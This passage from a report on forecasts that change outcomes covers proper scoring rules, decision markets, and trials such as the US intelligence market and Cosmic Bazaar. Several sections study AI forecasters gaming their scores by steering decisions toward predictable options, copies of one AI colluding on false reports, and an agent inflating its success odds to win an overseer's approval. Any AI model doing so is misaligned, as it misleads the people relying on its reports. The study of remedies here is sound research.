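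Acting on a forecast can also stop people from finding out that it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, and this includes stem-cell transplant patients. If the machines improve enough to save them, the hospital won't notice, because none of them receive the treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that this matters even when the patients would have died anyway, because doctors still lose the chance to learn from the outcome. Similarly, a ministry that closes a training scheme because a model predicts failure can't observe whether the scheme would have succeeded.

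### When policymakers act on the forecast

In an epidemic, a self-defeating forecast may be the most useful kind. If officials respond to a forecast of rising Covid cases by ordering people to keep their distance, cases may fall, and the forecast will look wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this as a theoretical example and does not measure the effect of any real forecast in 2020. Such forecasts are a problem for judging forecasters by their record, because a warning that saved thousands of lives would count as a mistake.

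Forecasters can avoid the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead. A study of Covid forecasts in Germany and Poland, which Boeken and colleagues cite, did this on the grounds that new restrictions would barely affect the numbers so soon. But a government deciding whether to close schools for a term needs a longer-range forecast.

Central banks face a subtler version of the problem. A bank with an inflation target needs to know whether its current policy will meet the target, and it could use private forecasts to find out. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines proposals for a central bank to set policy using these forecasts, whether they come from professional forecasters or are inferred from the prices of financial assets. It finds that a bank usually cannot keep the private forecast strictly on target if forecasters understand what the bank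 is doing.

Suppose a central bank has an inflation target of 2 per cent and relies on private forecasts to decide when to act. The forecasters notice a rise in oil prices that will push inflation to 4 per cent unless the bank responds. Whether they forecast 4 per cent or 2, they will be wrong. If they forecast 4 per cent, the bank raises interest rates and inflation comes in at 2. If they forecast 2 per cent because they expect the bank to act, the bank sees no reason to raise rates and inflation reaches 4.

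A gentler rule allows a correct forecast but makes it less informative. Suppose the bank lowers inflation by *k* points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 2 per cent. The correct forecast is then 2 + 2/(1 + *k*) per cent:

| Strength of the bank's response (*k*) | Correct forecast of inflation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 9 | 2.2% |
| 99 | 2.02% |

The more strongly the bank responds to the forecast, the closer the forecast stays to 2 per cent, whatever happens to oil prices. With a strong response, a serious oil shock moves the forecast by only 0.02 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error, so the bank's own response has removed the information it wanted from the forecast.

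Bernanke and Woodford also warn that when a central bank follows forecasts more loosely, several paths for the economy may each be consistent with what everyone expects, much as with the bank run. They conclude that private forecasts may still contain useful information, but that a central bank needs its own explicit model of the economy. Some central banks have since made their own forecasts central to policy. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford describes how the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand forecast the economy using the interest rates they intend to set, and use these forecasts to justify their decisions publicly.

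### Forecasting each option separately

The central bank has this problem because it asks for one forecast that already includes its own response. It could instead ask for two forecasts, one of inflation if it raises rates and one if it does not. In the oil example, these are 2 per cent and 4 per cent, and both stay correct whichever option the bank chooses. Hanson's markets for a central bank work this way, with a separate price for each choice of interest rate.

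Boeken and colleagues apply the remedy to their Covid example. Officials order distancing only if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. As with the flood barrier, no single forecast is correct. So the forecaster publishes a pair:

- If officials do not order distancing, the chance of many cases is 100 per cent.
- If officials order distancing, the chance of many cases is 0.

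The officials compare the two forecasts and order distancing. Few people fall ill, as the forecast for distancing predicted. The other forecast was also correct, but it can never be tested, which gives a dishonest forecaster some room to mislead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly estimates future temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution, without predicting which one governments will bring about.

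Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, build the same idea into machine learning. Their model estimates what would happen to a person under each decision an official might make, instead of predicting a single outcome. Officials with different aims can then use the same estimates without retraining the model. One might choose the decision with the most predictable result, and another the decision with the best result for the person. The model can learn these estimates efficiently from data in which officials made their decisions at random. A welfare office might be able to collect such data, but a finance ministry could not.

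### Reactions that bypass the policy

Separate forecasts solve the problem only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the policy choice. In an epidemic, people read the news and stay home before the government orders anything.

Suppose that, without an order, hospitals have a 90 per cent chance of running out of beds if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability *q* for this case frightens people enough to reduce the chance to 0.9 − 0.5*q*. With an order, the chance is 10 per cent whatever anyone publishes. The conditional forecast for "no order" is then itself performative. Publishing 90 per cent would reduce the true chance to 45 per cent, and the only figure that would still be correct once published is 60 per cent.

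The estimated benefit of the order therefore depends on whether the forecast is public. It is 80 percentage points if the forecast stays secret and 50 if it is published, because some frightened people will already have done what the order requires. A ministry that asks for advice in private and later publishes it to justify its decision will be using the wrong figure either to make the decision or to justify it.

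A correct forecast still exists in this example, but that is not always so. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the policy, then for some patterns of reaction no conditional forecast is correct. They concede that it may be hard in practice to justify assuming the forecast has no such effect. It would be very hard for a bank in trouble. If a newspaper reports a 90 per cent chance of a run unless the government guarantees deposits, people may queue to withdraw their money while ministers are still discussing the guarantee.

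Forecasters can sometimes account for people's reactions to a forecast by making its estimates conditional on how people behave. They could estimate hospital admissions for each combination of a government order and a level of social contact, such as "no order, and people meet half as many others as usual". Those estimates would not depend on how many people read the forecast. But the ministry controls only the order, so somebody still has to predict how much people will meet, and publishing that prediction can change their behavior.

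Keeping a forecast secret is a simpler way to prevent a public reaction, but then outsiders can't check it before the ministry acts on it, and a leak could cause the reaction the ministry wanted to avoid. If the forecast is about local conditions, a government could instead measure the reaction by publishing it in only some towns, chosen at random. This wouldn't work for a warning about a national bank, because depositors in every town would soon hear of it.

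## Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

A forecaster with a correct forecast still needs a reason to report it. Governments can give her one by paying for accuracy, and developers similarly reward accuracy when they train an AI on forecasting questions. Both usually use proper scoring rules, which may stop rewarding honesty once a forecast influences the outcome or the choice of policy.

### Why the Brier score normally rewards honesty

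Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q*, and reports *p*. If the event happens, her Brier score is (1 − *p*)². If it doesn't, her score is *p*². Her expected score is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part on the right is the squared gap between her report and her belief, which is zero only if she is honest. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, from 0.25 for an even chance down to zero for a certainty. As long as her report cannot change *q*, it cannot change the second part, so she does best by reporting her belief.

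The same reasoning applies to other proper scores, including the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, developers already use this score, with the sign reversed, to train large language models to predict text. Training an AI to score well on questions about the future similarly pushes its forecasts towards the true probabilities, provided the forecasts don't affect those probabilities.

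The trouble starts when a forecaster can reduce the second part of the formula by making events more predictable.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

In the earlier petrol example, the true chance of a shortage becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p* once a newspaper publishes a forecast of *p*, so only a forecast of 50 per cent stays correct.

| Published chance | True chance afterwards | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
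|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. Announcing 0 or 100 per cent is slightly wrong, but it makes it much easier to predict whether there will be a shortage that week. These two forecasts tie for the best expected score, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would have no preference between them, even though a shortage is nine times as likely after a forecast of 100 per cent.

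Weaker influence produces smaller exaggerations. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies forecasts that move an event's true chance part of the way towards the forecast figure. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance on its own, and any forecast moves that chance a fifth of the way. An honest forecast of 70 per cent stays correct and has an expected Brier score of 0.210. Under Chan's formula, the best-scoring forecast is about 77 per cent, which raises the true chance to 71 per cent and improves the expected score to 0.207. A human expert might not lie for so small a gain, but a system that simply optimised its score would report the higher figure.

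Chan proves that this happens under every *strictly proper* scoring rule unless the chance is exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A rule is strictly proper if an honest report is normally the forecaster's only best choice. The direction of the lie depends on how people react. If predicting that a candidate is certain to win keeps the candidate's supporters at home, the forecaster gains by sounding less confident than she should.

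The possible error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a limit on this error when forecasts are judged by the Brier score. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by at most a fifth of a point, the best-scoring report on a yes-or-no question can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. For example, the forecaster might report 100 per cent when the true chance is 90 per cent.

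They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated patterns of reaction. The average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and true probabilities, and half the errors were above 0.076. Errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were therefore common. But the reactions were random and often strong, so the simulation can't show how far real readers' reactions would move forecasts from the true probabilities.

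### Repairing the score

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found a theoretical fix that applies when there is a known limit to how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome. However close to the truth the best-scoring report needs to be, some proper scoring rule will keep it that close. Their rule raises the stakes so steeply with the forecast probability that a forecaster loses more from even a small error than they could gain by making the event more predictable.

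The steepness is a serious drawback. In the petrol example, a rule that kept the error within 5 percentage points would penalise the same small misreport about 14 times as heavily near 67 per cent as near 50. A rule that kept it within 1 point would penalise it about 600,000 times as heavily. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee penalises misreports very unevenly, and warn that an AI trained on one might forecast badly where the penalties are small. If several forecasts would stay correct, the rule would still favour the highest or the lowest of them, regardless of the effect on the public.

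The repair also fails for questions with three or more outcomes, such as which of three parties will win an election. For these questions, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when only a limit on the forecast's influence is known.

Chan's alternative is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy, and to penalize her if an audit finds that her report differs from the true probability. This could suit a bank's chief economist, whose notes an auditor can read, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The auditor must also be able to tell a dishonest forecast from a plausible one, and an auditor who could do that reliably might not need the forecaster.

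Boeken and colleagues propose a more practical method for situations that recur. They remove unpredictability from the score and penalise the forecaster only for the first part, the squared error. If the newspaper publishes the same forecast over many weeks, it can compare that forecast with how often shortages followed, with a small correction for chance. Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent then have an expected score of 0.01, and the honest forecast of 50 per cent has a perfect score of zero. The method needs at least two comparable cases, so it could help a hospital or a benefits office but not a government facing a single bank run.

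### When the forecast changes the choice

A forecaster can also improve her score by steering the government towards a policy whose results are easy to predict. Suppose a health ministry is choosing between two schemes for shortening hospital queues. Scheme A has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the ministry's target and scheme B has a 60 per cent chance. The ministry adopts whichever scheme is forecast to be more likely to meet the target, and can score only that scheme's forecast, because nobody will see how the other would have done.

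| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Scheme adopted | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | B | 0.24 |
| 10% | 5% | A | 0.09 |

By understating the better scheme's chance of success, the forecaster cuts her expected score from 0.24 to 0.09. The ministry ends up with a scheme that will almost certainly fail, yet the forecaster's record looks excellent because her forecast for A was exactly right. Asking for a separate forecast for each option can ensure that a correct answer exists, but it gives the forecaster no reason to report it.

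The incentive favours predictable options, and sometimes those are good options. If B had a 95 per cent chance of success, its expected score would be 0.05 and the forecaster would gain nothing by lying. Near-certain success and near-certain failure get the same expected Brier score, so the danger is greatest when the best policy has an uncertain outcome and a worse policy is sure to fail.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the accuracy score cannot solve the problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that their result applies when a decision-maker consults one forecaster and always takes the option with the best forecast. In that case, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that she gets both her preferred option and an honest forecast for it.

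Decision markets have the same problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market forecast. The forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a 40 per cent chance. The last trader agrees with the forecast for wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. Traders earn money by improving the previous forecast, and the exchange cancels all bets on the rejected option.

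If she corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, which cancels her bet on solar. She earns nothing on wind because she had no improvement to make to that forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast and also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for her correction. The company then makes the worse investment because she wanted to be rewarded for what she knew. Earlier traders have less power to do this, since others can still correct them.

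### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues show how to restore honesty by choosing partly at random, which can also help to separate a policy's effects from the reasons for adopting it. The method has three steps:

1. The ministry collects a forecast for every option.
2. It draws lots, giving its preferred option most of the chances and every other option at least some.
3. It scores the forecast for the option it drew, and divides the score by the chance that this option had.

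Write *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ for the chances of drawing schemes A and B, and *S*ₐ and *S*ᵦ for the expected Brier scores of the two forecasts. The forecaster's overall expected score is

*r*ₐ × (*S*ₐ ÷ *r*ₐ) + *r*ᵦ × (*S*ᵦ ÷ *r*ᵦ) = *S*ₐ + *S*ᵦ

The chances cancel, so she expects the same total as if the ministry had tried both schemes and scored both forecasts, and she no longer gains by steering its choice. In the hospital example, honest forecasts give her an expected total of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If she claims that B has only a 5 per cent chance, her expected score for B worsens to 0.54 and her total to 0.63.

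Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions were more likely to be marked, students would concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and weighting the less likely ones more heavily.

As with randomised decision markets, the ministry must sometimes adopt the worse scheme. If it gives A a 5 per cent chance of being adopted, the probability of meeting the target falls from 60 per cent to 57.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market every option must have some chance of being chosen, however small, because forecasters have no reason to be accurate about an option that will never be tried. They acknowledge that a promise to take an undesirable action may not be credible.

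Very small chances again require very large payments, so a forecaster's pay could depend almost entirely on one unlikely draw. The proof assumes that she cares only about her average pay, not about this risk. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact chances they are giving each option, and that an AI would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from options that almost never come up. In markets, the proof covers only the profit from a single trade, so someone who trades repeatedly could still mislead the others and profit later by correcting them.

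### Paying for results

A ministry that refuses to draw lots could ask an expert to recommend a scheme and pay her according to how well it works. If she receives $1,000 when the target is met and nothing otherwise, her expected payment is $600 for recommending B and $100 for recommending A, so she has a financial reason to recommend B.

With this payment, the ministry learns which scheme is better but not how good it is. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* how to learn both by selling the expert shares in the result at rising prices. For example, each share might pay $1 if the adopted scheme meets its target, with the first share costing 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. An expert who thinks the scheme has a 60 per cent chance should keep buying until the price reaches 60 cents, so her purchases reveal her estimate.

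| Recommendation | Shares bought | Total price | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $0.55 | $1.00 | $0.45 |
| B | 60 | $18.30 | $36.00 | $17.70 |

The expert does best by recommending B and honestly reporting its chances. This does not contradict Othman and Sandholm, because the payment doesn't treat all outcomes alike. A sure success is worth far more to the expert than a sure failure, even though both are equally easy to predict.

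Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any payment rule under which the expert does best by recommending and forecasting honestly amounts to giving or selling her shares in this way. The ministry can therefore pay her to reveal only the average result she expects from the recommended option. If it also paid her for accuracy about the risk of a disaster, or about the rejected options, she would be tempted to recommend something easier to predict. The ministry also can't let any expert profit from failure, which rules out bets against the adopted policy, an ordinary part of trading in Hanson's decision markets.

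Boeken and colleagues loosen the first restriction when one option is clearly better. The ministry can reward forecasters mainly for results and add a bonus for accuracy, as long as the bonus is too small to change the recommendation. In the hospital example, success is worth 1 point and the schemes' chances of success differ by 50 percentage points, so a bonus of up to 0.4 points would not change the recommendation. If the chances were 59 and 60 per cent, the bonus would have to stay below 0.01 points. The ministry must know the smallest possible gap between the options' chances before it sees the forecasts.

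Paying for results also weakens the separation between values and predictions, because the expert now works towards the ministry's goal measure, which has gaps. Hudson objects that a decision-maker's values are often hard to write down, and that some outcomes could change those values or the decision-maker's ability to report them. The ministry could avoid writing down its values by paying afterwards according to how satisfied it was, but then the expert would have a reason to recommend whatever would please the minister.

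### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy uses at least two forecasters and requires neither lotteries nor a formula for success. Each forecaster's result is her own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the results always add up to zero.

Suppose two forecasters have the same information about the hospital schemes. If one gets the ministry to choose A by lying about B, she makes the task easier for both. Each then has an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the difference between their scores is zero and she gains nothing by lying.

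They might both say that B has a 5 per cent chance. To make this unstable, Hudson has the ministry rely on the most favourable forecast it receives for each option. If one forecaster instead reports B's true chance of 60 per cent, the ministry chooses B. The honest forecaster then has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the other has 0.54, so the honest one gains 0.30. Overstating a bad scheme's chances is also risky. If both claim that A has a 90 per cent chance, one can gain 0.64 by reporting the true 10 per cent, because the other's claim still gets A adopted.

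Hudson proves that in every *equilibrium*, a situation where no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report, the ministry takes its preferred option and all the forecasts for that option are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those with this zero-sum form can produce this result. Forecasters have less reason to be exact about rejected options, though badly wrong forecasts about them are still risky.

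A ministry may not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts. With two forecasters it can average the forecasts instead, but with three or more the guarantee can fail. Suppose A's true chance is 55 per cent and B's is 60, and three forecasters all report A's chance correctly but say that B has none. Even if one of them switched to reporting 100 per cent for B and zero for A, the averages would be 33 per cent for B and 37 for A. The ministry would still choose A, so no single forecaster could profit by exposing the lie.

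Hudson also tested the idea by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions in an invented world. The training rewarded them for the effect their forecasts had on a simulated decision-maker. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker did better. Competitive scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

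The main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the same things. A forecaster with inside knowledge of scheme A may gain by getting A adopted, because her advantage over the others is largest there. Hudson's networks sometimes disagreed and still did not learn to steer the decision, which is mildly reassuring. But people usually consult several experts because the experts know different things, and the theory does not yet cover that case.

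### Collusion between similar systems

Competition protects the ministry only if at least one forecaster will answer honestly when the others do not, and two copies of the same AI might not do this. If they always give identical answers, each gets a competitive score of zero whether the answers are true or false. A copy that expected the other to switch to honest answers whenever it did would therefore expect no higher score from switching.

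Hudson trained a network against a copy of itself, and the method worked. The training procedure held the copy's forecast fixed while adjusting the network, so the network learned as if its rival were independent. A deployed system that could reason about its copy might not treat the copy's forecast as fixed.

Hudson also considers groups of forecasters that change their reports together. This can help honesty, because several forecasters can jointly expose a lie that none could expose alone. A group that includes every forecaster can't raise its total score, so its members have no reason to collude if they care only about their scores. They might collude if they also cared about the decision, since lying together wouldn't lower their total score. A ministry could use systems from different developers, but it would have to check that they don't repeat one another's mistakes.

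### Forecasters who want a particular decision

Human experts often care which decision is made. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, proposes compensating an expert for whatever she loses when the decision goes against her wishes, so that she has nothing to gain by slanting her forecast. But the decision-maker has to know how much each decision is worth to the expert, and the experts with the most at stake would receive the most compensation.

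*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies a similar analysis to AI systems that need permission to act. An AI agent reports the probability that its plan will succeed. Its overseer rewards the agent for accuracy but also uses the report to decide whether to approve the plan. If the agent values approval, it has a reason to exaggerate the probability.

Suppose a plan is worth approving if its chance of success is at least 60 per cent, and approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.04 points on the Brier score. An overseer who approves every report of 60 per cent or more will approve some plans with a chance of only 40 per cent, because an agent that exaggerates by 20 percentage points loses only 0.2², or 0.04, on its score. Lovén and Tarkoma would raise the approval threshold to 80 per cent. For an agent with a 60 per cent plan, the value of approval just offsets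 the loss from claiming 80. An agent with a 55 per cent plan would lose 0.0625 by claiming 80, which is more than approval is worth, so it reports honestly. The overseer then approves all the plans with at least a 60 per cent chance of success and no others.

The reports are no longer accurate, because the agent reports 80 per cent for every plan between 60 and 80 per cent. The overseer also needs to know how much the agent values approval. If approval were worth more than 0.16 points in this example, even an agent with a plan below 60 per cent could gain by claiming certainty, and no bar would separate the good plans from the bad.

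### What this means for AI forecasters

These theorems describe a forecaster that chooses its reports to maximize its expected score, taking its own influence on the outcome into account. An AI that learns only from past events is not rewarded for influence, because its forecasts come too late to change those events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several training methods that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast lead to correct forecasts.

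Hudson lists ways an AI could come to exploit its influence anyway. It might compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, or carry habits learned on historical questions into a setting where it has information showing that people will act on its answers. Future developers might also use different training methods. Competition between suppliers could have the same effect, and governments could create such competition by accident. If several ministries each use a different forecaster, and the treasury renews the contracts of those with the best Brier scores on adopted policies, the treasury will favour any forecaster that happens to steer its ministry towards predictable failures. The treasury could reduce this risk by having all the forecasters answer the same questions and comparing their scores on each one.

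The evidence for this kind of steering comes from proofs and small simulations, and none of it shows that forecasting systems in actual use steer. Hudson's networks learned to steer because they were deliberately rewarded for it. An ordinary accuracy record would not show whether a system steers, because the misleading forecasts would be for policies that nobody adopted, which therefore could not be checked against results. To look for steering, a government could adopt some minor policies at random, or ask a second forecaster, whose answers could not affect the choice, about the options for which the first had predicted poor results.

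## What trials of prediction and decision markets have shown

Prediction markets' success at forecasting events, which supporters of futarchy often cite, does not establish that markets choose policies well. Traders could predict every election correctly and still give bad advice on tariffs if their prices reflected the reasons for adopting a tariff instead of its effects, or if some traders stood to gain from the tariff. Governments have tested markets and tournaments for forecasting events, but recent trials in which market prices choose between options, or advise on them, have come from cryptocurrency organisations.

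### The Pentagon's cancelled market

In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began work on the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. People would have traded contracts on political events in the Middle East. They could have combined several events in one contract, so the prices could have provided conditional forecasts. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz discussed the project in 2004. They thought conditional markets could reveal useful information but warned that such markets leave "the usual problem of disentangling correlation from causation".

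On 28 July 2003, before the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market had opened, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan told reporters that it would let people bet on assassinations and terrorist attacks. A small corner of the sample screens on the project's website had shown contracts on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden called the idea "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", and the Pentagon cancelled the market within a day.

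Hanson later studied the press coverage and found that better-informed articles were more favourable. A blogger at Econlib (2005) had formed the same impression after noticing that daily papers were more scornful than slower publications. However, Hanson was judging coverage of his own project. Nobody traded on the market, so there is no record of how well it would have forecast events.

### The US intelligence agencies' market

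The agencies had more success with a market hidden from the public. From 2010 to 2020 they ran one on their classified network, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

Researchers compared the market with 41 of the agencies' own reports, which many analysts had worked on and the agencies considered high-quality. They put 99 questions drawn from the reports to the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", experienced analysts read each one and estimated the probability it implied. Those estimates missed the outcome by 42 percentage points on average, and the market by 30. The market was still badly calibrated. Of 15 events to which it gave a chance of around 70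 per cent, only four happened.

*Too soon to tell* (2019), a commentary on the comparison, argues that the market had advantages. Its forecasters had volunteered, so they may have been unusually good with numbers, and they regularly learned how accurate they had been. Analysts writing for a policymaker's deadline may have no chance to update a forecast. The readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. When two or more answered the same question, their estimates differed by at least 50 points about a quarter of the time. Some of the reports' error may therefore come from vague writing, but officials who relied on the reports had to interpret the same sentences.

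A second comparison was between the intelligence market and the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited forecasters from the general public for a tournament funded by the agencies. The team's best method was a *prediction poll*, in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them. The formula gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the poll was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market, with an average error score of about 0.15 against the market's 0.23.

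Journalists turned this into the claim that superforecasters had beaten analysts with access to secrets by 30 per cent. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, explain that no such comparison exists, because the poll mixed superforecasters with ordinary ones and the analysts were using a market. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb (2022), reports that when the project's public forecasters traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the public's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the poll's lead therefore probably came from the formula used to combine its forecasts.

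The market predicted events better than the reports did, and a well-designed poll did better than the market. None of the forecasters recommended a policy.

### Why officials ignored the forecasts

Over the market's whole life, analysts cited it in perhaps 10 to 20 finished reports, by one official's estimate. Its funding ran out in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why so few had used it:

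| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use it, and no office was responsible for it | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate it was | 48% |
| It was hard to use | 8% |
| Its methods were not transparent | 8% |

The researchers found most of the interviewees through their own forecasting contacts, so the interviewees may have liked such tools more than most officials do. Even so, one had seen the market as a pastime for bored colleagues, and another suspected that middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes.

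The low figure for transparency is surprising, since market prices come without reasons. But several interviewees did want to know who had made the forecasts and why. People may not have used the market enough for many of them to raise this complaint.

The lack of interest matters more for policy advice. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20 or 40 per cent chance of happening. Another thought the designers set out to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". An official deciding whether to send aid to a country wants to know what the aid would change. Knowing the chance of a coup there by December may not help her much.

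### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government started a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 took part each month. Forecasters used only public information to answer 30 to 40 open questions, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, and the site ranked them by accuracy. They were anonymous, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, and this may have made them less afraid of being known for their mistakes. By February 2023 the tournament had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that had begun asking some of the same questions.

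Officials seem to have paid attention to the forecasts at least once. In October 2020 the forecasters gave a higher risk of jihadist activity in Mozambique than officials had assumed, which led others in government to look more closely, and the risk turned out to be real. This account comes from an extract from The Economist's article in a thread on a Canadian military forum, *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*. One success can't show how often the forecasters were right, but it suggests that such a tournament could realistically help busy officials decide where to look.

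### Whether the money has to be real

The American market used points and Cosmic Bazaar ranks its forecasters, but defenders of commercial prediction markets often insist that prices are accurate only when traders can lose real money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, the entrepreneur Servan-Schreiber (2026) disputes this with a test that grew out of the row over the Pentagon's market. In 2003 he ran NewsFutures, a play-money market, and he bet Wolfers a bottle of wine that it would predict as well as TradeSports, a large real-money market.

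Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a play-money prediction market with a real-money one over a full season of American football, more than 200 games, and entered both in a contest against 1,947 individual forecasters. The play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. Servan-Schreiber concluded that money "did not matter at all".

Football is a favourable test for play-money markets because fans know a lot about the teams and enjoy showing it. Technicalities and colleagues list two later studies. One, on European football, also found no real difference between play-money and real-money markets. The other, by Rosenbloom and Notz in 2006, found that the two were about equally accurate on sport but that real-money markets were more accurate on other subjects.

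Servan-Schreiber compared prediction markets on four political contests with surprising results in 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. He found his play-money market, Hypermind, 16 per cent more accurate than the American real-money market PredictIt and 17 per cent more accurate than Britain's Betfair. But four contests are a very small sample, and he founded Hypermind. The market's longer record is better evidence, because across more than 1,000 questions, events it priced at 80 per cent happened very close to 80 per cent of the time. Still, good calibration alone would not rule out that real money could have done better.

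His explanation is that everyone in a play-money market starts with the same amount, so a trader can gain influence only by being right repeatedly. In a real-money market, a rich newcomer can move the price on the first day. A government that reads the price that day gets the newcomer's opinion, even if Hanson is right that such people eventually lose their money.

Real money seems to be optional for forecasting events, at least if prizes or pride keep people interested. Decision markets are harder to run without it, because some traders have a stake in the decision and losing points may not deter them from trying to sway it.

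### What real money attracted in 2026

Real stakes also gave people reasons to misuse secrets and interfere with the facts. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors accuse a Special Forces soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, of using confidential information to win $400,000 by betting on Maduro's removal, according to Cohen's *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* (2026). They say he helped plan the raid and staked $33,934 on the site Polymarket. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial opened on 7 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). Polymarket had already referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026).

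Insider trading makes a market price more accurate because the price then reflects what insiders know, which is why Hanson wants informed officials to trade in decision markets. But in a market on whether a secret raid will happen, a sudden price rise could warn the target. An insider who can influence the decision also has a financial reason to bring about the outcome they bet on.

Other gamblers tried to change the evidence that settles a bet. On 10 March the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. Polymarket users had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel on particular days, and intercepted missiles did not count. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) recounts that people with money on the bet pressed Fabian to change the story. Somebody circulated a fake screenshot of him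 agreeing to do it. One man claimed that the report would cost him and others $900,000 and threatened to spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian, and the messages mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings. Fabian did not change the report.

Servan-Schreiber also lists manipulated temperature readings among the year's scandals. A weather contract pays out according to an instrument's reading, so anyone who can tamper with the instrument can profit without knowing anything about the weather. In July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, citing weak integrity (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

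If a government used markets to choose policies, its statisticians would face the same pressure. Hanson's safeguard of taking the median of figures from several agencies would make results harder to corrupt. It would have been less useful in March, when the bet depended on one journalist's account of one missile.

### The Optimism grants contest

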